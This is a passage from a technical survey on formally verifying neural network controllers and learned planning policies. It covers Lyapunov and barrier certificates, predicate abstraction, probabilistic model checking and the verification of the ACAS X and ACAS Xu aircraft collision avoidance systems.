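CLIPPER never split a neuron in these tests. The networks were small, and most of the looseness came from the plant. In the car model's network, only seven of the 500 neurons were unstable in the first pass. With the same number of parts, splitting states in the middle of a run gave final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the initial states, but took somewhat longer.

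Larger networks are still hard to verify, as a test with a camera-based controller shows. The car has to brake before it hits a stationary obstacle, and a second network generates its camera images. Cai, Fan and Bak had divided the possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells, and their method could neither prove nor refute safety for 3,868 of them. CLIPPER settled 1,116 of these. For 1,105 of them, a simple calculation was enough without analyzing the network, because the car would stop in time even with the weakest braking command the network can give. Reachability analysis settled only 11 more, and 2,752 remained open.

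## Can a certificate replace the computation of reachable states?

A certificate can replace the computation of reachable states if someone can find one, which is the hard part. A certificate is a function of the state that meets certain conditions at every point of a region. These conditions concern single steps, so the verifier doesn't have to follow the system through time, and errors cannot build up from step to step as they do in reachability analysis. The conditions still prove a property for runs of unlimited length.

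### Lyapunov functions

A Lyapunov function V proves that a system converges to a target state. It is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls with every step, much like the energy of a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl. For a closed loop g, the α,β-CROWN tutorial by Li and colleagues writes the last condition as

V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ) · V(x), for some κ > 0

After t steps, V is at most (1 − κ)^t times its initial value, so it shrinks toward zero and the state approaches the target, the only place where V is zero.

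The toy rover from the previous section follows x(t+1) = x(t) + 0.5 u(x(t)), and its network returns u(x) = −x. Each step halves the offset, so V(x) = x² falls to a quarter of its value and κ is 0.75. This inequality covers every step, including those after the tenth, where the reachability analysis of this loop stopped.

The verifier can check the conditions only within some box, and a run might leave the box while V is still falling. Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperlyve*, use a test system in which this happens:

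dx/dt = −x + xy, dy/dt = −y

Every run converges to (0, 0), but one that starts at (10, 10) first reaches x ≈ 8,100. A function that decreases along runs everywhere in the box from −10 to 10 proves nothing about the part of this run outside the box.

The usual remedy is to limit the guarantee to a level set, which contains the states in the box where V is below some threshold ρ. The verifier proves that from every state in the level set, the next state is in the box and V falls by the required fraction. The next state is therefore also in the level set, and by the same argument so is every later state. The level set is part of the region of attraction, the set of all starting states from which the system converges to the target.

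### Barrier functions and inductive invariants

A barrier function h proves safety instead of convergence. It has to meet three conditions:

- h is zero or positive at every initial state.
- h is negative at every forbidden state.
- No step leads from a state where h is zero or positive to one where it is negative.

A run therefore starts on the safe side and can never cross to the other. For continuous motion, the third condition becomes a limit on how fast h may fall:

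rate of change of h ≥ −α · h, for some α > 0

Far from the boundary, h may fall quickly. At the boundary, where h is zero, it may not fall at all.

Suppose the toy rover must stay within a meter of the center line, and let h(x) = 1 − x². The linear bounds on the network allow an error of 0.5 in the turn rate, so the next offset is at most 0.5|x| + 0.25. Since |x| is at most 1 in the corridor, the next offset is at most 0.75 meters and h stays positive. This one calculation proves, without any split, that the rover never leaves the corridor.

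Model checkers use the same argument. The set of states where h is zero or positive contains all initial states and no forbidden ones, and no transition leads out of it. Such a set is called an inductive invariant in model checking. When PDR proves a system safe, it produces one, such as the set of states in which the other rover's charge is odd on the ridge and even everywhere else.

Inductive invariants and neural barrier functions differ in how people find and check them. If a finite model is safe, its reachable states form an inductive invariant, so one always exists and PDR eventually finds one. A neural barrier function comes from training, and a network of a given size may have no weights that make it a valid barrier. A SAT solver decides each check exactly, while a network verifier has to bound the barrier function h over infinitely many states.

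A Lyapunov function resembles the decreasing quantity in a liveness proof. That quantity is a nonnegative whole number, which cannot decrease forever, so the system must eventually reach its goal. Because V is real-valued, it can keep halving without reaching zero, and it proves only that the rover gets ever closer to the line. The factor κ still bounds the number of steps the rover needs to enter any small region around the target. The toy rover, for example, is within ten centimeters of the line after four steps.

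### Why tools leave out the target

The bounds that proved the toy rover safe prove that V decreases only where |x| is greater than 0.5, so they do not prove that the rover converges. At an offset of 0.8 meters, they put the next offset at no more than 0.65, so V must decrease. At 0.3 meters, they allow a next offset of 0.4, although the true one is 0.15. After a split at x = 0, the bounds prove a decrease for every nonzero x.

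This split works so well because it falls exactly on the target and the network is a straight line on each side. With a tanh network or a nonlinear plant, some error remains in any box that contains the target. The decrease that the verifier has to prove, 0.75x² for the toy rover, shrinks to zero at the target, so even a tiny error is enough to block the proof.

Further splitting helps but can't complete the proof. If a verifier bounds V separately before and after the step, over offsets from a to b, then V is at least a² before the step and at most 0.25b² after it, so the proof needs b to be less than 2a. Each box therefore covers less than half the distance from its outer edge to zero, and no finite number of boxes reaches zero. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024), an early application of α,β-CROWN to Lyapunov functions, directs extra splits near the target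 for this reason.

Most tools leave a small region around the target out of the proof. Yarbrough and colleagues exclude a radius of 10⁻⁶ and report radii between about 10⁻⁴ and 0.1 for competing tools. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) point out in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* that such a proof does not establish asymptotic stability. The proof can still be useful. For the toy rover, the unsplit bounds show that any excess over half a meter from the target at least halves with each step, and that a rover within half a meter stays there.

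*Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) excludes a small level set of V instead of a box, and proves that every run enters this set in finite time and never leaves. A separate argument can also cover the excluded region. For a controller that keeps an iron ball floating under a magnet, *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) uses an SMT solver away from the target. Near the target, where the loop is almost linear, it proves convergence using the eigenvalues of the linearized loop.

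### Training the controller and certificate together

For the toy rover, x² was an obvious guess. For a real system, researchers usually train a second network to serve as V, often together with the controller. Ledesma Martin and Pauli's procedure is typical:

1. Train the controller to imitate a standard linear controller.
2. Train V for this controller.
3. Train both networks on sampled states, with a penalty wherever V fails to fall.
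4. During training, follow gradients to the states with the worst violations and add them to the training data.
5. Let a verifier check the whole region. If it finds violations, add them to the data and return to step 3.

The penalty at a state x is max(0, V(g(x)) − V(x) + δ), where δ is a safety margin. A penalty of zero on all samples does not prove that V decreases at the states between them, so the verifier must still check those states. The design of V can reduce this work. Ledesma Martin and Pauli's most successful network is positive away from the target whatever its weights are, so the verifier only has to check the decrease.

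Chang, Roohi and Gao introduced a loop of this kind in *Neural Lyapunov Control* (2019), using the SMT solver dReal as the verifier. Li and colleagues later found that this method did not ensure that the controller holds the system still at the target. If the target is not a resting point, the system cannot converge to it, so the guarantee was unsound.

The 2024 work with α,β-CROWN gave the verifier the plant, controller and V as a single computation and searched for the largest level set that passed. The 2025 paper by Li and colleagues extended this to continuous time, where the verifier must also bound the gradient of V. For a two-variable oscillator, α,β-CROWN took 4 seconds and dReal took almost 11 hours. Kaulen and colleagues report that a newer technique, which discards parts of the search region that need no further checking, can more than halve the verification time for neural Lyapunov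 functions.

Training on counterexamples alone rarely succeeds from a poor starting point. Li and colleagues therefore precede the counterexample stage with one that samples states inside and outside the estimated region of attraction and enlarges the training region as the controller improves. They tested the stages separately and together on a cart that balances a pole. With the counterexample stage alone, no controller passed even a test on simulated runs. With the first stage alone, every controller passed that test but none passed formal verification. With both stages, every controller passed the simulation test and formal verification.

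*Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (2024) trains controllers and their certificates on worst-case bounds, as Gowal and colleagues did with classifiers. It divides the region into boxes of states and splits any that remain unproved. According to the tutorial, this made a controller for a drone moving in a vertical plane five times faster to verify than one trained with counterexamples.

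### Results from 2025 and 2026

The table lists some of the largest certified regions for neural controllers. Sizes are areas or volumes in the units of the state variables, so only sizes for the same system can be compared.

| Source | System | State variables | Region size | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues (2025) | Pendulum with a strong motor | 2 | 2,947 | 4 seconds |
| Li and colleagues (2025) | Cart balancing a pole | 4 | 306 | 21 hours |
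| Ledesma Martin and Pauli | Pendulum | 2 | 821 | 4 minutes |
| Ledesma Martin and Pauli | Car following a circle | 2 | 56 | 73 seconds |
| Yarbrough and colleagues | Robot arm with two joints | 4 | 0.38 | 53 minutes |

The times for Li and colleagues cover only the final verification. Those for Ledesma Martin and Pauli include all training, and those for Yarbrough and colleagues include training the certificate for an existing controller. The size given for the robot arm is the size of the whole box where the conditions hold, and the level set inside it may be smaller.

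The region for the cart is about 330 times as large as the one that *Certified Training* achieved. Reachability tools could not fully verify the cart-pole benchmark at ARCH, but that benchmark had a different controller and different requirements, so the results do not directly compare the two methods.

A neural certificate is not always the best choice. For the car, Ledesma Martin and Pauli got their largest region from a plain quadratic function, with an average size of 56, compared with 24 for the best neural function. For the pendulum, the neural function gave the larger region, at 821 compared with 324 for the quadratic.

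Yarbrough and colleagues speed up the check by using a ReLU network as V. Such a network divides the state space into pieces and is linear on each, so its lowest value on a piece is at a corner. The tool can therefore check that V is positive by evaluating the corners. The slope of V is constant on each piece, so only the plant and controller still need bounds. For the robot arm, the tool checked all 3,010 pieces of a finished certificate in 143 seconds. α,β-CROWN, which was given the same certificate to check as a single problem, did not finish within an hour, even with a GPU.

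Other certificates may work for larger systems. In *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026) trained a controller and a contraction certificate for a drone with ten state variables in under ten minutes. Contraction means that any two runs move closer together, under a distance measure that a second network learns. Their method verifies a whole box of states at once by checking 2ⁿ corner cases in parallel for n state variables, or 1,024 for ten.

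### When the search fails

A search for a certificate can fail even when the controller is good, because the search may be limited to the wrong class of functions. The test system with the long detour converges from every starting point, yet mathematicians have proved that no polynomial is a Lyapunov function for it on the whole plane. Yarbrough and colleagues used a small ReLU network to certify it on the box from −10 to 10 in about eight seconds.

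Whether the search for a certificate succeeds also depends on the choice of conditions. *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* (2025) compares several sets of barrier conditions for systems with random disturbances. For one example system, the search failed in all four tests with one set of conditions and succeeded in all four with each of two other sets. A model checker's counterexample is much more informative than a state where V rises, because the counterexample is an actual run of the model, while the rise may only mean that V is the wrong function.

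Even a successful search can certify only some of the starting states from which the controller works. For the floating iron ball, V also decreases well outside the certified region, which suggests that the controller works from some states there too.

A certificate also depends on the equations of motion. If each command moved the toy rover five times as far as the model predicts, the next offset would be −1.5x and the rover would swing further from the line at each step, even though V = x² would still be a valid certificate for the model. Engineers can build some tolerance for error into the conditions. If wheel slip changes the offset by at most 0.1 meters per step, the offset after a step is at most 0.5|x| + 0.1. This bound still proves that the rover stays in its corridor and settles to within about 0.2 meters of the line, but the proof does not cover larger slip.

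Most published examples have few state variables. Li and colleagues spent 58 hours on a drone with six state variables, and proved only that runs never leave a certain level set. For a drone with twelve, all of the more than one million runs they simulated converged, but longer searches still often found states that violated the Lyapunov conditions. They attribute the difficulty to the many products in the continuous-time condition, which linear functions bound poorly.

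Yarbrough and colleagues certified an epidemic model with ten variables in 77 seconds, but the model contains no neural controller. They also proved that checking a ReLU Lyapunov function is co-NP-complete, so the worst-case running time probably has to grow exponentially. A certificate removes the time horizon from the problem, but the verifier still has to cover a region that grows quickly with the number of state variables.

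## Can model checking handle a planner whose policy is learned?

Model checking can handle a planner with a learned policy, but so far only if the network is small. Such a planner can keep its hand-written domain model, with discrete states and actions, while a trained network replaces the search and picks the next action in each state. A model checker can explore this system like any other transition system, as long as it can compute which action the network would pick.

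Many tools check only single decisions, such as whether a network could choose to drive forward when an obstacle is directly ahead. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) describes these checks as the most mature kind of verification for policies trained by reinforcement learning. Like other open-loop checks, they do not cover what happens after the action, so they cannot prove that no run ends badly.

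### What changes when the policy is fixed

In the repaired model of the rover with a base, a ridge and a study site, 12 states are reachable. In two of them, the rover is stranded at the site with no charge. Suppose a network has learned to stow the antenna whenever it is deployed, and otherwise to act as follows:

- At base, it recharges unless the battery is full, and then drives to the ridge.
- On the ridge, it drives to the site if it has at least 3 units of charge, and otherwise to base.
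- At the site, it drives to the ridge.

Starting with a full battery, the rover now cycles through only five states: base with charge 4, ridge with 3, site with 2, ridge with 1, and base with 0. It is never stranded, so the policy is safe even though the domain model permits unsafe runs.

The state space is smaller, but the verifier can no longer tell from the preconditions which transitions are possible, because that depends on the network's weights. It can find out for a single state by running the network once, but for a large set of states it needs an open-loop proof about the network.

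### Policy predicate abstraction

Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann (2022), in *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, combine the two kinds of reasoning. Their method groups states by predicates, which are yes-or-no conditions such as "the charge is at least 2". All states that give the same answers belong to the same group. The method then builds a graph of the groups. An action connects one group to another if there is a state for which all of the following hold:

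1. The state belongs to the first group.
2. The action's precondition holds in it.
3. The action leads from it to the second group.
4. The network picks this action in it.

Ordinary predicate abstraction uses only the first three conditions. If no path in the graph leads from a start group to a group with an unsafe state, the policy is safe for runs of any length. The proof also covers actions with several possible outcomes.

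For the rover, suppose the predicates distinguish the three places and whether the charge is 0, 1, or at least 2, which gives nine groups. The graph has no connection from "ridge, at least 2" to "site, 1", because only a rover on the ridge with exactly 2 units could make that move, and in that state the network drives home instead. The search reaches six of the nine groups, and the rover is not away from base without charge in any of them. Because the graph is an over-approximation, the six include "base, 1", which the real rover never enters.

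A solver has to check these conditions for very many pairs of groups, and the fourth adds a case distinction for every neuron. Vinzent and colleagues therefore first let the state variables take any real value, so that they can use Marabou, a solver specialized in neural networks. If Marabou finds no solution, there is no connection between the two groups. If it finds a solution with a fractional value, such as a charge of 2.5, the method splits the problem into "at most 2" and "at least 3" and tries again. Without such shortcuts, the method hardly ever finished.

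They tested it on four planning problems to which they had added unsafe states. A racing car must not hit a wall, a robot stacking six or eight blocks must not put too many on the table, a sliding puzzle must not reach certain tile positions, and a truck must not cross a bridge with too heavy a load. Each network had two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons.

Explicit search, which runs the policy from every start state, verified each racing policy in less than a second but ran out of memory on everything else. Bounded model checking needs one copy of the network for every step. It found some violations of up to three steps, but outside the racing problem it never checked more than seven steps in 12 hours. Predicate abstraction proved the block-stacking policies safe from all start states, and the puzzle policy safe from 4,839 of 4,900 groups of start states. On the racing problem, it proved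 nothing until every state had its own group.

Verification with a fixed policy sometimes took less computation than checking the domain model alone. This happened with fine groupings, where the policy ruled out many groups that the model allowed. With coarse groupings, each query about the network covered a large region of inputs, and the extra work made verification take more computation overall.

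### Choosing the predicates automatically

In the 2022 experiments, people supplied the predicates, and the method worked well only when the grouping was neither too coarse nor too fine. Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann (2023), in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, automated the choice of predicates with counterexample-guided refinement. Their tool starts with no predicates. When it finds a path to an unsafe group, it looks for a matching run in the domain model. If there is none, it refines the groups in the usual way.

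If a matching run exists, the tool evaluates the network on each state in it. This can reveal a kind of false alarm that ordinary planning models don't have, in which the run is possible but the network would select a different action. Suppose the path leads from the ridge to the site, and in the matching run the rover is on the ridge with charge 1, where the network would drive it home. The path includes the step to the site only because the same group contains another state, such as the ridge with charge 3, where the network would drive the rover to the site. The tool then adds the predicate "the charge is less than 3", which separates these two states.

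The boundary between two of a network's decisions can be much more complicated than such a threshold, so the tool may have to repeat this many times. It checks only one matching run in each round, because checking all of them would again require a copy of the network for every step. The method is still complete, because there are finitely many states and every round splits at least one group.

The table shows how long the tool took on some of the policies. In the block-stacking problems, a failed move raises the cost of moving that block later, and some networks take these costs into account.

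| Problem | 16 neurons per layer | 32 neurons per layer | 64 neurons per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks, ignoring costs | Safe, 9 s | Safe, 13 s | Safe, 82 s |
| 4 blocks, with costs | Safe, 6 min | Safe, 10 min | Safe, 7.0 h |
| 6 blocks, ignoring costs | Safe, 4 min | Safe, 5 min | Safe, 1.6 h |
| 8 blocks, ignoring costs | Safe, 8.1 h | Undecided | Undecided |
| Sliding puzzle, ignoring costs | Unsafe, 5 min | Safe, 11.1 h | Safe, 11.7 h |

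The tool proved 14 of the 27 policies safe, found violations in six, and left seven undecided after 12 hours. Vinzent and colleagues also encoded the networks for nuXmv, a general model checker, and tried six of its algorithms. These found the same six violations, three of them faster than the tool did, but proved no policy safe. Each violation took at most four steps, so a short search was enough to find it.

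In these results, a policy that gets stuck on its first move counts as safe, because the run stops when the network picks an action whose precondition doesn't hold. A common remedy is to let the network choose only among the applicable actions, but this makes the solver queries more complicated. Vinzent and Hoffmann (2024), in *Neural Action Policy Safety Verification*, extended the method to such policies and brought its speed close to the original's.

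The method also works for policies that aren't neural networks. *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Jain, Cascioli and colleagues, 2024) applied it to ensembles of decision trees, which learned the policies about as well as networks and were easier to verify. Each tree only compares state variables with thresholds, much as the predicates do.

### Bounding the probability of failure

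If a rover's wheels sometimes slip, it may be impossible to prove that the rover can never get stranded, so the useful question is how likely it is to get stranded. Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann (2026), in *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, compute lower and upper bounds on the probability that a policy ever reaches an unsafe state. The bounds apply to the worst start state and to runs of any length. If the model leaves some outcomes open without giving them probabilities, the method uses the outcomes that make reaching an unsafe state most likely.

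The counterexamples are now sets of runs, whose probabilities cannot always be added together. Suppose two runs lead to an unsafe state, each with a probability of 6% but from different start states. If both start states are in the same group, the risk computed from the graph is 12%, although the risk from either state is only 6%. The method then has to put the start states in different groups.

The tests used 32 policies for versions of the block, puzzle and truck problems in which chance events can be dangerous. The method narrowed the probability of failure to within five percentage points for 16 of them. For a network with 64 neurons per layer that stacks four blocks, the method took two hours to show that the worst-case probability of failure is between 17% and 19%. Ten of the 16 policies had a failure probability of at least 95%, so most of these results were proofs that a policy was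 dangerous. For another ten policies, the method ran out of time or memory after showing only that the probability was between 10% and 100%.

General probabilistic model checkers did far worse. Vinzent and colleagues translated the networks into the input languages of five such checkers, including PRISM and Storm. Storm solved one policy, and the other four solved none. The networks in the 2026 tests had at most 128 hidden neurons in total and were no larger than those of 2022.

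### Policies that choose at random

*Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020) handles systems with continuous states by dividing the state space into regions in which the network always picks the same action. The randomness comes from faults, such as a command that fails or runs twice with a known probability. The regions become the states of a Markov decision process, and a model checker computes the highest probability of failure in this model within a fixed number of steps, which is an upper bound on the real probability.

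Some networks return a probability for each action, and the planner then picks an action at random using those probabilities. The probabilities vary between states in the same region, so *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) uses an interval Markov decision process, in which every transition has a range of probabilities. A mixed-integer solver finds the lowest and highest network output for each action in a region, and the method converts these into limits on the action's probability. If a range is too wide, the method splits the region.

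Suppose a car's policy brakes with a probability of 90% to 95% throughout a region, and the car crashes only if it fails to brake at two steps in a row. The worst case is a 10% chance of not braking at each step, so the probability of a crash is at most 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%.

Bacci and Parker tested policies with two hidden layers of 32 or 64 neurons. They proved that a paddle would always keep a ball bouncing for 20 steps, that a car following another car had at most a 3.1% chance of colliding within seven steps, and that a balancing pole had at most a 5.7% chance of failing within six steps. These were typically the longest horizons they could check in three hours.

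The shape of the regions can determine whether a bound is useful. For the ball, with a wide range of starting positions and speeds, one analysis with rectangular regions gave an upper bound of 63% on the probability of failure. With octagonal regions and otherwise identical settings, the analysis proved that the same policy never fails.

### Building the policy's Markov chain

If the reachable states are few enough, a tool can run the network in each one and record where its actions lead. The result is a Markov chain, a model with probabilities but no choices, which an ordinary probabilistic model checker can analyze.

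Suppose again that each of the rover's drives has a 10% chance of using a unit of charge without moving it. Starting at base with a full battery, the tool finds 11 reachable states, so it runs the network 11 times. The chain gives the same 81% chance of a successful first trip as the best policy in the earlier example. But the policy sends the rover out again after every return, so the rover has a 100% probability of eventually being stranded. A bound on the risk over a fixed number of steps can therefore be low even when the risk over unlimited time is high.

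*Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) describes a tool that builds such a model from a domain model, a trained policy and a requirement in temporal logic, and passes it to Storm. The tool also handles policies that choose actions at random. Treating the policy as if it always picked its most likely action would be simpler, but could miss a dangerous action that the policy picks 10% of the time.

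The tool only evaluates the network, so any architecture works as long as the network's choice depends only on the current state. Storm then computes the probability for the policy itself, rather than a bound from grouped states. The number of reachable states limits this method because the tool has to visit them one by one.

### Estimating the probability from sampled runs

Statistical model checking avoids state explosion by simulating random runs and counting how many satisfy the specification. In 2022, Gros and colleagues applied it to neural network policies and called the method "deep statistical model checking". Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues explain in *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) that the network serves as an oracle that supplies the action at each step of the simulation. Gros and colleagues tested the method on a racetrack problem,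 and a toolbox called MoGym now combines it with training.

A standard formula gives the number of independent runs needed to estimate a probability to within ε, except for a chance δ that the estimate is further off:

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

About 18,400 runs are enough to keep the error within one percentage point with 95% confidence, regardless of network size or the number of states. Keeping the error within a tenth of a percentage point requires 100 times as many.

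Statistical model checking can treat the network as a black box of any size, but it still needs an executable model of the problem. Like any random testing, it cannot prove that failure is impossible. If the model allows several outcomes without assigning them probabilities, the simulation must choose among them by some rule, and the estimate then holds for that rule, not for the worst case.

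## What happened when both approaches were applied to aircraft collision avoidance?

Both approaches found dangerous advice when applied to ACAS X, a family of collision avoidance systems from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). ACAS X stores its decisions in large tables that engineers computed from a hand-written model. Researchers also trained neural networks to stand in for some of these tables, so verifiers could study the same kind of decision logic in both forms.

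### From a model to a table to 45 networks

After a series of mid-air collisions in the 1970s, the FAA developed an onboard warning system called TCAS, which all large commercial aircraft now have to carry. ACAS X is its successor. The version for airliners tells the pilot to climb, descend or hold a vertical speed. The version for unmanned aircraft, ACAS Xu, can also command turns.

The design starts from a Markov decision process that describes how two aircraft might move during an encounter. A near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, carries a large penalty. Each alert carries a small one, because pilots would stop trusting a system that warned them constantly. Dynamic programming then computes a score for each advisory in each state of a grid. In flight, the system looks up the scores and picks the best advisory. In planning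 terms, the Markov decision process is the domain model and the table of scores is a policy.

For turns, ACAS Xu chooses among five advisories: weak left, weak right, strong left, strong right and "clear of conflict", which means that no maneuver is needed. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one by 3. The choice depends on seven variables:

- the distance to the other aircraft, called the intruder
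- the direction in which the intruder lies
- the intruder's heading
- the speed of each aircraft (two variables)
- the time until the two are at the same altitude
- the previous advisory

The resulting table originally took up hundreds of gigabytes. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, started from a version that engineers had already reduced to 120 million states and just over 2 gigabytes. Older certified aircraft computers would need a version smaller than about 120 megabytes. A network with about 600,000 parameters took up 2.4 megabytes and chose a different advisory from the table in 2% of states, but it ran 50 times slower than the table. Julian and colleagues therefore trained 45 small networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until vertical separation is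 lost. Only one network runs at a time, so they were slightly faster than the table.

In 10 million simulated encounters, the final networks had a near-collision probability of 1.45 in 10,000, compared with 1.47 for the table, so compressing the table did not reduce safety on average. Julian and colleagues pointed out that simulations cannot guarantee correct behavior in every state and suggested formal verification.

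### Safe regions for the table-based system

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, analyzed the airliner version, which gives only vertical advice. Its table divides the state space into more than 29 million regions, too many for a direct proof about the whole system, so they worked out where each advisory is safe, proved the result, and compared it with the table.

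Their proofs use differential dynamic logic, a logic for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion. Its programs can choose between alternatives, test conditions, follow differential equations and repeat. The formula p → [α] q means that if p holds at the start, q holds after every possible run of the program α. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) gives the ACAS X theorem in this form:

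(init ∧ L) → [((advisory; ?L ∪ skip); acc; motion)*] no collision

L describes the states in which an advisory is safe to follow forever. In each round, the system either keeps its advisory or issues a new one that passes the test L. The pilot may then choose any acceleration that complies with the advisory, and the aircraft move. The star means that the rounds can repeat any number of times, so the theorem has no time limit. Jeannin and colleagues checked the proof in KeYmaera X, a proof assistant for this logic.

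To find L, they considered the slowest response that still complies. Suppose two aircraft are flying level at the same altitude and approaching each other at 800 feet per second, and the system tells one pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute (25 feet per second) or more. The model assumes the pilot accelerates upward by at least a quarter of gravity. If the pilot reacts at once, then t seconds later an aircraft that has reached the required speed has gained at least 25t − 39 feet, so it needs about 5.6 seconds to gain 100 feet. In that time the gap shrinks by about 4,440 feet, and 500 feet must remain, so the advisory is safe if the intruder is at least 4,950 feet away. A pilot who climbs harder gains more height. The actual proof uses symbols instead of these numbers, so it also applies to later versions of ACAS X.

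More detailed models include a delay before the pilot reacts. They also allow for later corrections, since an advisory that would be unsafe if followed forever may be safe if the system can still strengthen or reverse it. All the models assume that the intruder holds its vertical speed and that neither aircraft turns or changes its horizontal speed.

The comparison covered the 648 billion combinations of state values stored in the table and took about eight days on a cluster with 480 processor cores. Jeannin and colleagues counted a conflict only if the table's advisory failed the safety condition and another advisory would have passed. They repeated the count for 16 combinations of pilot delay and acceleration.

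| Condition on the advisory | States checked | Conflicts found |
|---|---|---|
| Safe if followed forever | 196 billion | 14.8 to 15.5 billion |
| Safe if later advisories can correct it | 648 billion | 32 to 899 million |

Most of the conflicts in the first row arise because ACAS X often deliberately waits or starts with mild advice to avoid disturbing the pilot, then strengthens it if necessary. The conflicts in the second row are more worrying because a later advisory may come too late. Still, a conflict does not prove that a collision will follow, since the conditions are sufficient for safety but not always necessary.

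In one conflict, the aircraft with ACAS X is climbing at 1,980 feet per minute. An intruder 600 feet above it is descending at 1,500 feet per minute, and the two will pass each other in 20 seconds. If both continue, the climbing aircraft will pass about 560 feet above the intruder. The table gives the advisory "do not climb". If the pilot obeys and levels off, the aircraft will pass about 30 feet below the intruder, unless a later advisory corrects the mistake. The ACAS X team had found the same behavior in simulations and was already changing it in a later version.

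Jeannin and colleagues call the comparison a thorough test of the table, not a verification. It assumes perfect knowledge of both aircraft's positions and speeds, and it checks only the stored states, while ACAS X interpolates between them. An earlier study by von Essen and Giannakopoulou applied probabilistic model checking to a Markov decision process based on the ACAS X design. That study could compute the probability of undesirable events, but it used the design model's simplified motion. Jeannin and colleagues derived their safe regions from an independent model of the physics, so their comparison can find errors that a check based on the design model would miss.

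### Ten properties of the networks

In 2017, Katz and colleagues used their Reluplex algorithm to check the 45 ACAS Xu networks, each with 300 ReLU neurons. They wrote ten properties describing how the networks should behave, some of which applied to nearly all the networks and others to only one.

| Property | Result | Time for settled cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1. If the intruder is distant and much slower, "clear of conflict" scores well enough | Proved for 41 networks, 4 undecided | 110 hours |
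| 2. In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst choice | Violated by 35 networks, proved for 1 | 23 hours |
| 3 and 4. If the intruder is directly ahead, the advisory is not "clear of conflict" | Both proved for 42 networks | 11 hours |
| 5. If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advisory is "strong right" | Proved for 1 network | 5 hours |
| 7. If the vertical separation is large, the advisory is not a strong turn | Undecided for 1 network | – |
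| 8. If the vertical separation is large and the last advisory was "weak left", the next is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | Violated by 1 network | 11 hours |
| 6, 9 and 10. Consistent advice in other regions | Each proved for 1 network | 83 hours |

The developers considered the violations of property 2 acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advisory even when the intruder is far away. The violation of property 8 was a real error. It confirmed a difference between the network and the table that had already appeared in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

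These results were impressive at the time. The general-purpose solvers Z3 and CVC4 answered none of eight much simpler questions about two of the networks within four hours, while Reluplex answered each within 93 seconds. However, Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic for speed, so rounding errors could in principle have made a proof wrong.

The ten properties are now a routine benchmark. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 186 combinations of network and property, with a total time limit of six hours, an average of just under two minutes each. Reluplex needed about ten days in total for the cases it settled.

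Binary decision diagrams, which symbolic model checkers use to store sets of states, can also represent the ACAS Xu tables exactly. In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) built one diagram for each previous advisory, shrinking a 944-megabyte table to between 1.8 and 2.8 megabytes. To check a property, they intersect the diagram of the system with the states the property covers and the advisories it forbids. If the result is empty, the property holds for the whole table; otherwise, every state in it is a counterexample.

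Property 8 holds for the table, which supports the view that the network's violation was a compression error. But properties 1, 2, 5 and 7 fail for at least two of the five tables. This does not necessarily contradict the proofs by Katz and colleagues. They checked properties 5 and 7 on one network each, for cases where the previous advisory was "clear of conflict", and both properties hold for the corresponding table. Property 1 concerns a score, which the diagrams do not store. The failures do show that the properties were plausible guesses about good behavior, which the original system was not known to satisfy.

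Boniol and colleagues also compared five of the networks with the tables. The networks matched the tables in 92% to 99% of the states where no maneuver was needed, but in only 57% to 70% of the states that required a turn. Overall agreement is high because most states need no maneuver, so it is a poor measure of agreement in the states that matter most, where a turn is required. Some of the disagreement may come from different versions of ACAS Xu, because these tables have almost 90 million states each, while the table that Julian and colleagues compressed had 120 million in total.

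The five diagrams together take up about 12 megabytes, well below the limit that led engineers to try networks. But they leave out the scores, so unlike the tables and networks, they cannot be used to weigh up several intruders at once.

### Working backward from collisions

None of the ten properties requires the aircraft to avoid each other. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) examined whether they do by checking the networks in a closed loop with the two aircraft.

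The assumptions favor the system: the sensors are perfect, the aircraft obeys each command immediately, both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies straight. If the networks fail under these conditions, the cause cannot be sensor noise or a slow pilot response.

Their method rounds the state to a grid before the network reads it. A finite number of rounded states then stands for the infinitely many real ones, and the verifier only has to run the network on each, whatever the network's size or design. The method works as follows:

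1. Divide all near-collisions into small cells, according to the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings, the previous command, and whether their vertical separation is changing.
2. For each cell, compute exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier if a given command was in force.
3. Run the networks on the rounded versions of these earlier states, and keep only those in which they give that command.
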